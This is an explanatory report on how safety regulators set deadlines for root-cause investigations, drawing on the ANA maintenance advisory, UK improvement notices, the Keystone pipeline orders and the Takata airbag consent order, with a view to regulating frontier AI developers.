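# Deadlines for root-cause investigations: how safety regulators set them, and whether they could work for frontier AI developers

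## What a dated root-cause order is and who can issue one

A dated root-cause order is a binding instruction from a safety regulator that tells one organisation to find out why a dangerous failure happened and report the answer by a set date. The regulator can also fine the organisation or make it repair the damage. Whether such orders could work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends a good deal on what has happened in older industries when deadlines arrived.

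### An airline with a month to answer

On 14 April 2026, the civil aviation bureau of Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) sent the president of All Nippon Airways (ANA) a "business improvement advisory" (*航空輸送の安全の確保に関する業務改善勧告*, 2026) about two maintenance jobs from November 2025. The ministry asked for a report by 15 May, 31 days later.

At Osaka's Itami airport, a mechanic working at night on an Airbus A321 filled it with a hydraulic fluid that ANA prohibits. The manufacturer permits the fluid, but ANA bans it so that staff don't mix up fluids between aircraft types. A colleague pointed out the mistake. The mechanic, who had the authority to sign off the work, decided that it did not matter technically, let the aircraft fly and wrote a false maintenance record. Later the mechanic told the colleague to correct the error without the company noticing, and the colleague deliberately kept no record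 of the job. A supervisor heard about it and felt uneasy but was too busy to step in. At Narita two weeks earlier, another mechanic had judged a damaged rail in the hold of a Boeing 767 freighter to be a minor defect, and the aircraft left without the repair it needed.

Neither case put a flight in much danger, but the repetition troubled the ministry. In October 2024 it had given ANA a stern warning because staff at Fukushima airport had pumped up a tyre that they knew needed replacing. The measures ANA adopted after that warning had not worked. The ministry now told the airline to analyse the factors behind the new cases, rework the 2024 measures, retrain its mechanics, and search its maintenance data for other improper work, reporting what it found without waiting for the deadline. In a separate letter the same day, the ministry warned that it might order ANA to dismiss its safety manager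 if the airline did not improve.

Strictly speaking, all this was advice. MLIT's guidelines on aviation sanctions, *航空の安全に係る不利益処分等の実施要領* (2024), rank the ministry's responses by severity. Oral guidance, a stern warning and a business improvement advisory are administrative guidance, which is not binding. A business improvement order, a suspension of up to six months and the loss of the licence are more severe, and they are binding. If an airline fails without good reason to do what an advisory asks, the ministry can issue an improvement order, and an airline that breaks the order risks suspension. ANA therefore had good reason to treat 15 May as a real deadline, even though missing it was not an offence.

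On the day of the advisory, a month before the analysis was due, ANA and its parent company announced penalties for 50 executives, according to Kyodo in Japan Today. ANA's safety report for fiscal 2025 gives the result of that analysis in one sentence, which says that mechanics need to be able to put safety first and that the organisation needs to understand errors properly so that people find it easy to report them. That is closer to a remedy than a cause. The report then lists eight measures. The filing to the ministry may well go deeper, but the published version does not explain why someone who knew the rules chose to hide a mistake with a fluid that the manufacturer allows.

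### The vocabulary, in a kitchen

Suppose a family comes home to a freezer full of thawed food because the breaker on the kitchen circuit has tripped. The tripped breaker immediately set off the loss, but if the family only resets it, they will lose food again. It tripped because the freezer shared a circuit with a heater and a kettle, and together they drew more current than the circuit could carry. The overloaded circuit is the *root cause*, because removing it prevents the incident from recurring. The freezer's temperature alarm also had a flat battery, so nobody noticed for a day. The flat battery is a *contributing factor*, because it made the loss worse but would not have thawed anything alone.

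*Root-cause analysis* is the structured work of tracing the thawed food back to the wiring. A *corrective action* either removes a cause or limits the harm it can do, so moving the freezer to its own circuit and replacing the battery both count. If the family gives each action a date and a named person, they have an *improvement plan*, which an outsider can check.

Even in this example, people could disagree about the root cause. They could trace it further back, to the landlord who put the whole kitchen on one circuit. A lightning strike could also have tripped the breaker, so someone should switch everything on and see whether it trips again. It is just as hard to decide where to stop in the ANA case. The wrong fluid corresponds to the breaker, and the ministry listed possible causes behind it without ranking them. It said that staff put finishing the job ahead of following the rules, and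 that managers did not keep close enough track of who was cutting corners.

### Three deadlines that people confuse

A company may face separate deadlines for notifying the regulator of an incident, explaining why it happened, and completing the correction. ANA notified the ministry of the Narita case after nine days and of the Itami case after 29. Its explanation was due on 15 May. The ministry set no date for completing the correction. It asked for the measures "promptly", and its guidelines provide for progress reports and, where needed, inspections.

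A company can meet one of these dates while still far from meeting the next. ANA Wings, a regional airline in the same group, received a stern warning on 29 August 2025 after a string of incidents. In the last, a plane landed at Wakkanai without radio contact with the airport, when a bird-control vehicle may have been on the runway. The ministry asked for a report by 19 September, according to The Star's *Japan's Transport Ministry issues stern warning to ANA Wings* (2025). ANA Wings filed its report on that day, explaining why its safety management was weak and setting out its preventive measures. But when ANA published the group's safety report in 2026, the Japan Transport Safety Board and the airline's own in-house panel were still working on the cause of the Wakkanai landing.

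Three to five weeks seems to be normal for this ministry. J-CAST's *JAL国内線CA飲酒事案、国交省が厳重注意* (2026) describes how two Japan Airlines cabin attendants drank past the company's cut-off and delayed a flight. The ministry gave the airline from 12 June to 17 July 2026 to report. StarFlyer, a smaller carrier that had let replacement dates for infant life jackets lapse, filed its report on 9 June, about a month after its own warning. Fukuoka Now's *StarFlyer Submits Safety Reform Plan* says the airline admitted to poor safety awareness and suggested that its culture may have put operations ahead of proper reporting. ANA's answer was also about culture. Both answers may be correct, but a company can reach that sort of answer in a month without testing anything. It also helped that everyone already knew what had physically happened, which is not the case when a part fails for no visible reason.

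Companies also set themselves such deadlines. The ANA group aims to produce preventive measures within 90 days for reportable events that stem from human error. It did so in 68 of 72 cases (94%) in fiscal 2025, up from 21% in 2017. These figures count plans submitted and do not show whether the errors stopped.

### Investigators, regulators and the company

Independent accident investigators, such as the Japan Transport Safety Board or the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, look for causes and publish findings. They can recommend changes but cannot order them. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, they should publish a final report within 12 months of an accident when possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary. AVweb's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* reports that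 a 2025 submission to that agency found completed investigations for only 140 of 268 airline accidents from 2018 to 2023. The airline association IATA later gave a completion rate of 63% for 2019 to 2023.

The investigation into the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, is among those still open. Shortly before the first anniversary, a person with direct knowledge of the inquiry told Reuters that the case was very complex and needed more time (relayed by ARY News, *India prepares interim, not final, report as Air India crash anniversary nears*, 2026). Specialist bodies whose whole job is to find causes often cannot do so within a year, so we should expect less of a company that has one or three months.

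A regulator such as MLIT can order a root-cause analysis, but it usually leaves the work to the company because the company holds the records and equipment and employs the people who were there. However, the company also has a stake in the findings, and its evidence can be unreliable. The Itami mechanic had falsified the maintenance record, and the ministry found that the two Japan Airlines attendants had lied when their employer questioned them. In ANA's case, the ministry did some checking of its own, with an inspection from 28 to 30 January, before it wrote the advisory.

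### The legal instruments

Regulators can impose a dated order or negotiate one. A British improvement notice requires a named person to fix a breach of the law within a set period. A corrective action order, which the US pipeline regulator uses after a failure, can also require an analysis of why the pipe failed. In a consent order, the company agrees to the terms, as the airbag maker Takata did in 2015. A confirmatory letter is less forceful: the US nuclear regulator records what a plant's owner has already promised to do and can still issue a formal order. Lawmakers can also set a fixed time limit in a general rule instead of an individual order, as the EU did in the AI Act for reporting serious incidents.

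New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, requires a safety improvement plan only when it has reason to believe that a licence holder did not take the remedial steps it demanded after a safety assessment. NZTA then approves the plan, with any changes it wants, and the holder must carry it out within the agency's timeframes. This gives NZTA more control than the Japanese ministry had over ANA. But by then NZTA has already decided what needs fixing, so the plan is a schedule for known remedies.

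### The British improvement notice, step by step

Under section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can serve an improvement notice on anyone the inspector believes is breaking health and safety law, or has broken it in circumstances that make a repeat likely. The inspector must name the provision and give reasons. The notice sets a deadline for fixing the breach, which cannot fall before the time for an appeal runs out, normally 21 days. An appeal goes to an employment tribunal and suspends the notice until the tribunal decides or the company withdraws the appeal. While no appeal is pending, the inspector may extend the deadline. Failing to comply is a crime, punishable on indictment by up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both.

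The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates Britain's railways, served an improvement notice on West Coast Railway Company on 30 June 2026. The company had not stopped people from leaning out of moving trains through drop-light windows, which slide down to open. ORR's public list, *Improvement notices 2026* (2026), gives a compliance date of 30 September, later extended to 11 November. The company complied. If an activity poses an imminent risk of serious injury, ORR can instead serve a prohibition notice, which stops the activity. ORR rarely uses either kind of notice. Its *Investigation and enforcement* records four improvement notices and no prohibition notices for 2024 to 2025.

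*Improvement and prohibition notices*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states that the facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution. After two track workers died at Margam in 2019, ORR served two notices on Network Rail that July, and more than five years later a court fined the company £3.75 million. Anyone writing a frank account of causes in such a system has to consider that a prosecutor may read it. The Japanese ministry partly addresses this concern by not basing sanctions on what it learns through its voluntary reporting scheme. It can also reduce sanctions for an airline that reports its own violation and had a working safety system.

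The larger limitation is that British notices set deadlines for correcting known failings, not for finding their causes. ORR's 2026 list has nine notices, with initial periods from 41 to 130 days, and in every one ORR had already identified the failing. In August 2025, an excavator riding on a wagon on the Dean Forest heritage railway struck a footbridge and brought it down. ORR investigated, found significant failings in safety management, and served its notice the following May. The cause had been found by then, and the notice set a deadline only for correcting the breach.

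Section 21 more or less forces this, because it depends on a contravention. A company that does not know why its equipment failed may not be breaking any law. In one notice on the list, ORR found that Network Rail had not properly assessed the risk to its workers from vibrating tools. The law requires that assessment, so failing to do it properly was itself the breach. A legal duty to investigate incidents would let a regulator set a deadline for an investigation in the same way. Japan's ministry can act on facts that impair transport safety even where it finds no violation.

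### Six features for comparing cases

Orders differ in six respects that bear on whether they work. The ANA advisory fills them in like this:

| Feature | What it covers | ANA advisory, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that lets the regulator act | Two maintenance violations, after a warning for a similar one in 2024 |
| Interim restriction | A limit on operation while the company seeks the cause | None; ANA kept flying while it searched for other improper work |
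| Date | The day the answer is due | 15 May 2026 |
| Standard of proof | How sure the company must be, and how it must show it | A thorough analysis of factors, with no test of what would count as one |
| Reviewer | Who judges the answer | The ministry |
| Default consequence | What will or may happen if the company has not established the cause by the date | Nothing specific; the threats of a binding order and of the safety manager's dismissal applied to a failure to improve |

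## Pipelines: the 90-day failure analysis and the Keystone orders

The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), can act once it finds that a pipeline is dangerous, whereas a British inspector has to find a breach of the law before serving an improvement notice. PHMSA can therefore order a company to investigate a failure whose cause is still unknown. Its standard order after a serious failure allows 90 days for a root-cause analysis. PHMSA has issued at least six such orders for one oil pipeline, Keystone, which runs from Canada to Oklahoma and Illinois. A consultant explained the failure each time, but another failure followed each of the first five.

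### A finding of hazard

PHMSA issues corrective action orders under a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 60112, following the procedure in 49 CFR 190.233. It must first find that running the pipeline is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment. It can then order the operator to shut the line, restrict its use, or inspect, test, repair or replace it. The orders "do not allege probable violations", according to *Pipeline Safety* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. To fine the company, PHMSA must open a separate case.

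Normally the operator gets notice and the chance of a hearing before PHMSA issues an order. If PHMSA decides that waiting would probably lead to serious harm, it can issue the order at once and offer the hearing as soon as practicable afterwards. Federal regulations assign a presiding official to these hearings, where the company can contest the order. Speed is the main difference from the British notice, which an appeal suspends. PHMSA issued its orders one day after a 2022 spill in Kansas and three days after a 2025 spill in North Dakota.

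### The April 2025 order, item by item

On 8 April 2025, an employee at the Fort Ransom pump station in North Dakota heard a bang, saw oil spraying across the next field and shut down the station within about a minute. The Keystone pipeline had split along a seam and released about 3,500 barrels. South Bow, which had taken over the pipeline a year earlier, lists the main requirements of the regulator's order on its *incident response* page: a shutdown, a pressure restriction, a review of earlier inspections, laboratory tests, a root-cause failure analysis, an evaluation of the pipeline's special permit and a remedial work plan.

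The shutdown covered about 45 miles of pipe, which had to stay closed until PHMSA authorised a restart in writing. South Bow also had to submit a restart plan for 1,025 miles of line, according to E&E News' *Keystone oil pipeline needs fixes after rupture, agency says*. The company replaced the broken section while three PHMSA inspectors watched, and oil flowed again on 16 April. With the cause still unknown, PHMSA limited the pressure at Fort Ransom to 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), 20% below the 1,252 psi at which the pipe had failed. It also ordered a pressure reduction on every part of Keystone that shared the failed pipe's diameter, seam type and manufacturing characteristics.

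PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026) says that an independent metallurgist was present on 13 April when South Bow selected and removed a 60-foot section of the failed pipe. Workers cut the section in two, wrapped it and sent it by truck to a laboratory in Houston under chain-of-custody procedures, which record who holds an item at each stage. PHMSA's investigators watched the testing there. The laboratory's report, Anderson & Associates' *Metallurgical Analysis of NPS-30 MP-171 Pipeline Incident* (2025), is dated 13 June, nine weeks after the order.

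A laboratory can establish how the steel broke, but the root-cause analysis also has to explain how the flaw got there and why the company missed it. South Bow hired an outside firm, Blade Energy Partners, for that analysis. Under the earlier Keystone orders, the operator had to hire a consultant that PHMSA approved.

Ninety days from the order was 10 July, but Blade dated its report 15 September, 157 days after the order. PHMSA can extend its deadlines for good cause, but its own report mentions no due date, extension or penalty for the time taken. In November, South Bow said that the federal government shutdown had delayed the release of the findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatigue Crack Caused a Keystone Pipeline Oil Spill in North Dakota* (2025). The company announced the findings in February 2026, and PHMSA completed its own report in March.

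The remaining demands covered more than the broken section. Keystone's special permit lets it run at higher pressures than other oil pipelines, and the order required an evaluation of whether that permit needed new or modified conditions, according to Transport Topics' *Keystone Pipeline Operators Aim to Restore Service April 15*. The remedial work plan is close to what this reference calls an improvement plan. By November 2025, South Bow had done six in-line inspections, in which a device travels through the pipe and scans its wall, and had dug up the line at 37 places, The Canadian Press (2025) reported. The line was still running at reduced pressure, and the company hoped to return gradually to normal operations in 2026.

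An order ends when PHMSA decides the pipeline is no longer hazardous, but the agency can lift the pressure restriction sooner. After a 2019 rupture, for example, it had lifted the restriction by July 2021, when the order was still open.

### What a pressure cut does

Oil under pressure stretches the wall of a pipe around its circumference. Engineers call this hoop stress, and for a thin-walled pipe they can estimate it from the pressure *P*, the diameter *D* and the wall thickness *t*:

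hoop stress = *P* × *D* / (2 × *t*)

Keystone's failed pipe was 30 inches across, with a nominal wall thickness of 0.386 inches. At its design pressure of 1,440 psi, the stress is about 56,000 psi, which is 80% of the 70,000 psi that this grade of steel is specified to withstand before it starts to deform permanently. The normal federal limit for oil pipelines is 72%. The pipe was at about 70% on the morning of the rupture and about 56% after the restart.

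Any crack elsewhere on the line that held at the higher pressure should hold at the lower one with some margin. This is true whatever started the crack, so PHMSA can impose the pressure cut before the investigation begins. The cut also gives the operator a reason to finish the investigation, because lower pressure generally means less oil delivered. If the analysis is late, the restriction continues. ANA, by contrast, kept flying a normal schedule while it investigated its maintenance failures.

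However, cracks keep growing, which shrinks the margin. After the Kansas spill, PHMSA limited pressure throughout Keystone to 1,296 psi, which stresses the steel to 72% of its specified strength. In 2025, the North Dakota pipe ruptured at 44 psi below that limit.

### Six failures and their explanations

Keystone began operating in June 2010. GAO counted 22 accidents up to the end of 2020, of which 18 released fewer than 50 barrels. That proportion, 82%, matched the average for American crude oil pipelines. The larger failures led to PHMSA's orders:

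| Failure | Barrels | Order | Cause given | Action elsewhere on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011, pump stations in North Dakota and Kansas | 408.5 | 2011 | The design did not allow for vibration at pump stations, and components failed | TC Energy modified risky connections by March 2012 |
| 2 April 2016, near Freeman, South Dakota | 400 | 9 April 2016 | A weld between pipes of different thicknesses failed | Inspection of similar welds on the affected segment by June 2016 found no such defects |
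| 16 November 2017, near Amherst, South Dakota | 6,592 | 28 November 2017 | A crack grew, probably from damage by a construction vehicle | Crack inspection and several digs by September 2018 found nothing similar |
| 29 October 2019, near Edinburg, North Dakota | 4,515 | 5 November 2019 | A badly shaped seam weld started a crack | Crack inspection with new technology across the system |
| 7 December 2022, near Washington, Kansas | 12,937 | 8 December 2022, amended 7 March 2023 | A flawed weld failed under bending stress | Pressure limit on all of Keystone |
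| 8 April 2025, near Fort Ransom, North Dakota | about 3,500 | 11 April 2025 | A crack from transport grew at a badly shaped seam weld | Lower pressure on similar pipe; inspections and digs |

GAO examined the first four, which were then the largest spills in Keystone's history, and reported that problems with the original design, pipe manufacture or construction caused all of them. Faulty pipe or welds accounted for three of the six Keystone accidents that PHMSA classed as affecting people or the environment, compared with 12% of such accidents nationally. Six accidents are too few to support a strong conclusion from this comparison. GAO relied on the consultants' conclusions and did not evaluate their methods.

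The 2016 leak was small, and a landowner reported it. The root-cause analysis traced it to a girth weld, which runs around the pipe and joins one length to the next. TC Energy, the operator at the time, searched the affected segment for similar defects and found none. Six years later a girth weld failed in Kansas and released 32 times as much oil. The 2016 leak was on the main line and the Kansas weld was on the Cushing Extension, a southern branch, so the earlier search seems not to have covered the Kansas weld.

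The two welds may have failed for different reasons. The South Dakota weld joined pipes of unequal thickness. TC Energy blamed the Kansas failure on bending stress and a flaw in the weld, which a fabrication shop had made to join the pipe to a fitting. A search for the South Dakota defect might have missed the Kansas one even if it had covered the right branch.

TC Energy restarted Keystone within weeks of the Kansas spill. PHMSA amended its order on 7 March 2023. On 21 April, 134 days after the first order, TC Energy (2023) announced that it and the regulator had received the independent analysis. The company presented the analysis as the end of the third-party investigation, but the pressure limit was still in force three years later.

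The legal consequences also lasted longer. Court papers from EPA (2026), the federal environmental regulator, set out a complaint that South Bow unlawfully discharged the oil into a Kansas creek. So even though a corrective action order alleges no violation, a company has to expect its opponents in a later lawsuit to want to read the analysis.

### Two nearly identical seams

When PHMSA issued the 2025 order, it had already noticed that the rupture resembled the one near Edinburg in 2019. Laboratory work confirmed a close resemblance. Berg Steel Pipe had made both pipes in 2008, to the same standard and from the same grade of steel, and both had cracked at the inner edge of the seam weld.

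The seam runs along the length of the pipe, where the mill joins the edges of a curved steel plate. The edges should meet in a smooth curve, but in both pipes they met at an angle of about 15 degrees, like the ridge of a shallow roof, a shape that concentrates stress at the weld. The mill welds the seam from the inside and the outside, and the two welds should line up. In the 2025 pipe they were out of line by 3.7 mm, and images of the 2019 pipe show a similar misalignment.

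The two consultants explained the cracks differently. In 2019, RSI Pipeline Solutions attributed the crack to the shape of the weld. It had considered whether repeated flexing on a railway wagon started the crack before the pipe was buried, but rejected the idea because the laboratory had not found the marks that a crack leaves when it grows in open air.

Blade found such marks in 2025. It also checked the idea by calculation. The changes in pressure since 2010 added up to 529.6 cycles at 1,348 psi, too few to grow a new crack to the point of rupture in 15 years. A crack through 5% to 10% of the wall must therefore have been there before the pipeline opened. Blade's model predicted a rupture at 1,305 psi, within about 4% of the actual pressure.

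The Edinburg pipe failed after only nine years and 291.4 full pressure cycles, so it too may have had a transport crack that the earlier analysis missed. But its plate edges were also misaligned by more than the industry standard allowed, which would have added to the stress. Investigators did not find this defect in the 2025 pipe. PHMSA does not settle whether the Edinburg pipe had a transport crack, but it points out that the 2019 investigation never looked at hydrogen, which can make steel less tough and which appeared in the 2025 fracture.

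This disagreement may not have mattered much for preventing another rupture. After Edinburg, TC Energy started an inspection programme that used ultrasound to look for cracks in and beside the seam weld, which was the right place to look. Crack-detection tools went through the North Dakota pipe in April and September 2020, when Blade estimates that the crack was already 30% to 50% of the way through the wall. According to the vendor's specification, the tools should have detected a crack that deep, but they missed it. By the time of the rupture, the crack had reached 79% of the wall thickness.

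The main problem between 2020 and 2025 was therefore the corrective action, which neither the company nor the regulator had tested well enough. PHMSA identifies the hydrostatic spike test as one that could have helped. The operator fills the pipe with water and briefly raises the pressure, in this case to 103% to 105% of the level at which the steel is specified to start deforming. A dangerous crack should then burst while the pipe contains only water. Keystone's operators did not use the test to check their inspection programme. PHMSA faults them for this, but its report does not discuss whether the agency should have ordered the test itself after 2019, when it had the power to do so.

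### How far the analyses reached

South Bow (2026) told investors that the characteristics of the North Dakota incident were "unique" and that the pipe and welds conformed to industry standards. PHMSA found that the pipe did not meet the pipeline owner's stricter purchase specification. Both statements about the pipe can be correct, because the industry standard that applied to it had no limit for misaligned seam welds. The next edition, adopted in October 2008, set a limit of 3 mm, which the pipe would not have met. The word "unique" is harder to defend, because a pipe from the same mill and year had broken at the same part of the weld.

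The analyses covered more than the broken metal. RSI's 2019 report criticised the manufacturing, the inspection of the new pipe and the earlier in-line inspections. It is less clear why the mill and the buyer both passed pipe that did not meet the owner's specification, or how much more of it is still in the ground.

There had been warnings while Keystone was under construction. PHMSA found in 2008 that some mills were supplying the industry with steel weaker than the rules allowed, and TC Energy eventually replaced 32 lengths of Keystone pipe for this reason. GAO treats the weak steel as separate from the four spills, but it was another failure of quality control in the same period. PHMSA's inspectors spent 351 days on site during construction. They told the builders about problems such as improper welds, but the agency took no formal enforcement action.

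PHMSA did draw wider conclusions, and it roughly doubled the time its inspectors spend on pipelines under construction. It also wanted a quality management system and an independent inspector for Keystone XL, a planned second line that TC Energy cancelled in 2021. These measures may improve new pipelines, but they don't improve pipe already in the ground.

This complicates the idea of a root cause. The badly made seams qualify as one, but the operator can't remove them without finding them first, and they could be anywhere along hundreds of miles of pipe. In practice, the cause South Bow could address was its failure to detect cracks. PHMSA calls the crack management programme ineffective but does not explain why managers relied mainly on ultrasound. The five people it interviewed were four employees who worked in the field or the control room and one person who leased the land. They could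 describe the morning of the rupture, but they were probably not the best people to explain how managers had designed the inspection programme.

The role of the higher operating pressure is also open to dispute. The permit came with 51 conditions, and five of the seven safety and technical specialists whom GAO interviewed generally agreed that these offset the risk. PHMSA officials told GAO that the higher stress had made no difference to the 2017 and 2019 ruptures, because both began with existing flaws. But existing flaws explain where the cracks began more than how fast they grew, even though the 2025 rupture, at about 70%, might seem to support the officials' view. Crack growth depends on years of pressure changes, and Keystone's permit segments had moved up to the 80% limit in 2016 and 2017. PHMSA's 2026 report also describes more damaging pressure cycles in the pipeline's early years.

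Blade's work also left a question unanswered. Its tests suggested that hydrogen had made the failed pipe less tough, so an unused length left over from construction should have been tougher, but it was weaker. The root-cause report listed this as an open item without explaining it, even though the investigators had the broken pipe, a spare for comparison and 15 years of pressure records.

South Bow's chief operating officer said in November 2025 that the inspections and digs since the rupture had shown no evidence of a systemic problem. The 37 digs are useful because they expose the pipe itself, but they cover very little of the line. The rest of the evidence comes from in-line inspections, and earlier ones missed the crack that caused the spill.

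## Takata airbags: a deadline with a recall as the default

PHMSA could keep Keystone's pressure limit in place while the cause of a rupture remained unknown, but an airbag has no similar setting that a regulator can lower during an investigation. In 2015 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave the Japanese parts maker Takata deadlines for explaining why its airbags were bursting. If Takata could not explain the failures or show that the airbags were safe, NHTSA could order a recall.

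The fault was in the inflator, a metal canister containing propellant, which burns in a crash to fill the airbag with gas. Takata's propellant was based on ammonium nitrate. In some crashes it burned too fast and burst the canister, sending pieces of metal at the people in the car.

### Seven years of changing explanations

Honda began the first recall on 11 November 2008. According to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order*, which the agency issued seven years later, the suspected cause at the time was a propellant press at Takata's plant in Moses Lake, Washington. Takata's *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016) gives a different sequence. In that account, the company was still working on a moisture theory in 2008 and turned to the press only in 2009. The two accounts agree that the explanation kept changing:

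| Period | Takata's explanation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2008 | Moisture reached the propellant after production | Inflators outside the first recall ruptured in 2009 |
| 2009 to 2010 | One type of press had compacted the propellant too weakly | Honda extended the recall to all propellant from that press |
| 2011 | Propellant from that press had got into other batches | Honda recalled every driver inflator with propellant from the years when the press was in use |
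| 2012 | None that fitted | An inflator with propellant from a different press ruptured |
| 2012 to 2013, passenger side | Someone may have switched off a press's automatic reject function, or propellant had sat in damp conditions at a plant in Mexico | Five carmakers recalled passenger inflators in April 2013 |

In each explanation, the cause was a mistake in the factory, so each recall covered only the inflators that the mistake could have affected. NHTSA began an inquiry into the first two recalls in November 2009 and had closed it by May 2010. Outside experts did not settle the cause either. In September 2010, early work by Fraunhofer, a German research institute that Takata had hired, was consistent with a manufacturing fault. Researchers at Penn State later proposed a theory about how the propellant burned.

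Between August 2013 and May 2014, NHTSA learned of six inflator ruptures in cars outside the recalls. All six cars had spent years in the heat and humidity of Florida or Puerto Rico. NHTSA opened a formal investigation in June 2014 and, that November, demanded that Takata declare its driver-side inflators defective. Takata refused until May 2015, when it reported defects in several types of inflator and blamed a combination of factors, including long exposure to heat and humidity.

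By the end of October 2015, carmakers were recalling about 23 million inflators, and NHTSA had confirmed 99 incidents in the United States, seven of which killed the driver. Some inflators had ruptured even though Takata seemed to have made them correctly. The agency wrote that nobody knew when, or if, the root cause would be definitively established.

### The order of 3 November 2015

NHTSA had evidence that Takata had reported defects late and had produced test reports with selective, incomplete or inaccurate data. Takata admitted the late reporting but not the inaccurate data. To settle the alleged violations, it accepted the following terms in NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

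Takata had to keep testing the inflators without a desiccant, or drying agent, and start similar tests on those with one, to establish how long each type would remain safe. It also had to update NHTSA frequently and pay for an independent monitor to watch the company for five years.

Takata could sign no new US contracts for ammonium nitrate inflators, with or without a drying agent. Under its existing contracts, it had to phase out the inflators without one. It had to cut these to less than half of its US supply of driver inflators by the end of 2015, less than 10% by the end of 2016 and none by the end of 2017. The same limits applied to passenger and side inflators a year later. NHTSA allowed small exceptions for spare parts.

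The penalty was up to $200 million, but Takata owed only $70 million of it unconditionally, in six instalments up to October 2020. Another $60 million depended on the six phase-out deadlines, at $10 million for each one missed. The last $70 million would fall due in stages if Takata signed prohibited contracts or if NHTSA discovered undisclosed violations.

By 30 June 2016, Takata had to give NHTSA a full public account of the ruptures, including its internal discussions and safety lapses. It could not claim that the account was confidential or legally privileged. Takata's lawyers wrote the account and dated it the day it was due.

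The order set deadlines of 31 December 2018 for inflators without a drying agent and 31 December 2019 for those with one. NHTSA could order Takata to declare a type of inflator defective, which starts a recall, if by its deadline neither Takata nor any other credible source had determined the root cause, or if Takata had not otherwise satisfied the agency that the inflators were safe.

None of the $200 million in fines depended on Takata finding the cause. NHTSA used fines to enforce actions Takata could certainly take, such as stopping production, and made a recall the default if Takata didn't find the cause, which might have been impossible. This seems sensible, because a fine for failing to find the cause would have encouraged Takata, which had already announced several causes, to announce another.

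The phase-out limited new production but did much less than a pressure cut on a pipeline, because millions of suspect inflators stayed in cars on the road and Takata could go on supplying new ones for up to three years. *The Takata Recalls*, a June 2016 report by the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, found that at least four carmakers were selling or planning to sell new vehicles with inflators that lacked a drying agent.

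### Who has to prove what

Under American vehicle safety law, a manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA must show that one exists before it can force a recall. The dispute with Takata over driver-side inflators lasted almost six months, from the agency's demand in November 2014 to the company's defect reports the following May. Doubt about the cause favours the company in such a dispute, because its product stays in use until the regulator has enough evidence to force a recall.

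The order reversed this from the two dates onwards. If the cause was still unknown and Takata could not show that the inflators were safe, NHTSA could order a recall without proving that they were dangerous. The U.S. Department of Transportation later said that carmakers would also have to recall the inflators with a drying agent unless those were proven safe. NHTSA explained in the order that Takata had studied the problem for at least eight years without a definitive answer, and that the agency did not think an indefinite investigation would serve the public.

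Takata might have had to recall the airbags even if someone had found the cause. If the cause was the propellant, the company would still have had to report a defect under the ordinary rules. The default mattered if nobody found the cause. NHTSA could also declare a defect at any time, without waiting for the deadlines, based on ruptures, test results or anyone's credible finding about the cause. Takata then had five business days to accept or dispute it.

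The order provided that the NHTSA Administrator "may" require a recall, so a recall was not automatic. NHTSA had to give notice and specify the types of inflator and vehicle, and Takata could present evidence and ask the agency to reconsider. The company gave up most of its legal defences but kept the right to argue that a recall order was arbitrary or unlawful. The order also set no minimum service life or acceptable failure rate, so Takata could not know in advance what would satisfy NHTSA.

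NHTSA also obtained these powers by agreement with Takata, which had violations to settle. A company with a clean record would have had less reason to accept such a clause.

### How investigators found the cause

NHTSA announced the root cause on 4 May 2016, six months after the order and more than two and a half years before the first date. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) credits three independent research organisations: Fraunhofer; Orbital ATK, an aerospace company working for a coalition of ten carmakers; and Exponent, an engineering consultancy. They were independent of NHTSA, but Takata was paying Fraunhofer and the carmakers were paying Orbital ATK. The agency had therefore hired laboratories in Ohio to check Takata's test results. It also asked an outside expert, Harold Blomquist, to review the researchers' findings, as it recorded in a later notice (NHTSA, 2016).

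Much of the evidence in Takata's report had built up over the previous four years. In 2012, Fraunhofer tested how well driver inflators kept out moisture, and found manufacturing defects and leaks. In May 2013, the consultancy BakerRisk calculated that a significant amount of moisture could seep into passenger inflators over long periods in hot, humid conditions. Fraunhofer's tests in 2014 indicated that repeated heating and cooling can speed up the movement of water into the inflator and from the small booster charge into the main propellant. Moisture and temperature swings together can also make the propellant more porous.

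Porous propellant has more surface to burn, so it releases gas faster. If the canister can't vent the gas quickly enough, the pressure rises until the metal breaks. The propellant takes years to degrade, which explains why new inflators passed their tests. Fraunhofer and Takata also found that the carmakers' standard validation tests did not reproduce the moisture that entered inflators on the road.

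All the investigations agreed that this happens even to a perfectly made inflator. Bad manufacturing can also make an inflator rupture, and it may explain some of the early cases. But eliminating every factory error would not have stopped the ruptures, while using a different propellant would have. As this report uses the term, the root cause was the choice of a propellant that degrades with moisture and temperature swings, for an inflator that could not keep it dry. NHTSA later called it a design defect.

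The deadline probably did little to produce this result. Orbital ATK had started work before Takata signed the order and already hoped to finish in 2016, and Fraunhofer had run its main moisture and temperature tests by 2014. The carmakers already had reason to want an answer, since they were replacing millions of airbags without knowing which others would fail. The order probably mattered more once the cause was known, because it gave NHTSA a ready-made way to turn that finding into a recall.

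### A recall by climate

NHTSA and Takata agreed to amend the consent order on the day NHTSA announced the cause. Under the amendment, Takata would declare defective all remaining front airbag inflators without a drying agent, in five stages ending on 31 December 2019. Takata estimated that this would add 35 to 40 million inflators to the roughly 28 million already under recall. The first stage, on 16 May 2016, covered about 14 million.

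NHTSA had concluded that these inflators, apart from some with manufacturing defects, were not yet unreasonably dangerous but eventually would be. The researchers projected that the propellant could become unsafe after six to nine years in Zone A (states with high humidity and large temperature swings), 10 to 15 years in the moderate states of Zone B, and 15 to 20 years in the cooler states of Zone C. Takata therefore began with older cars in Zone A.

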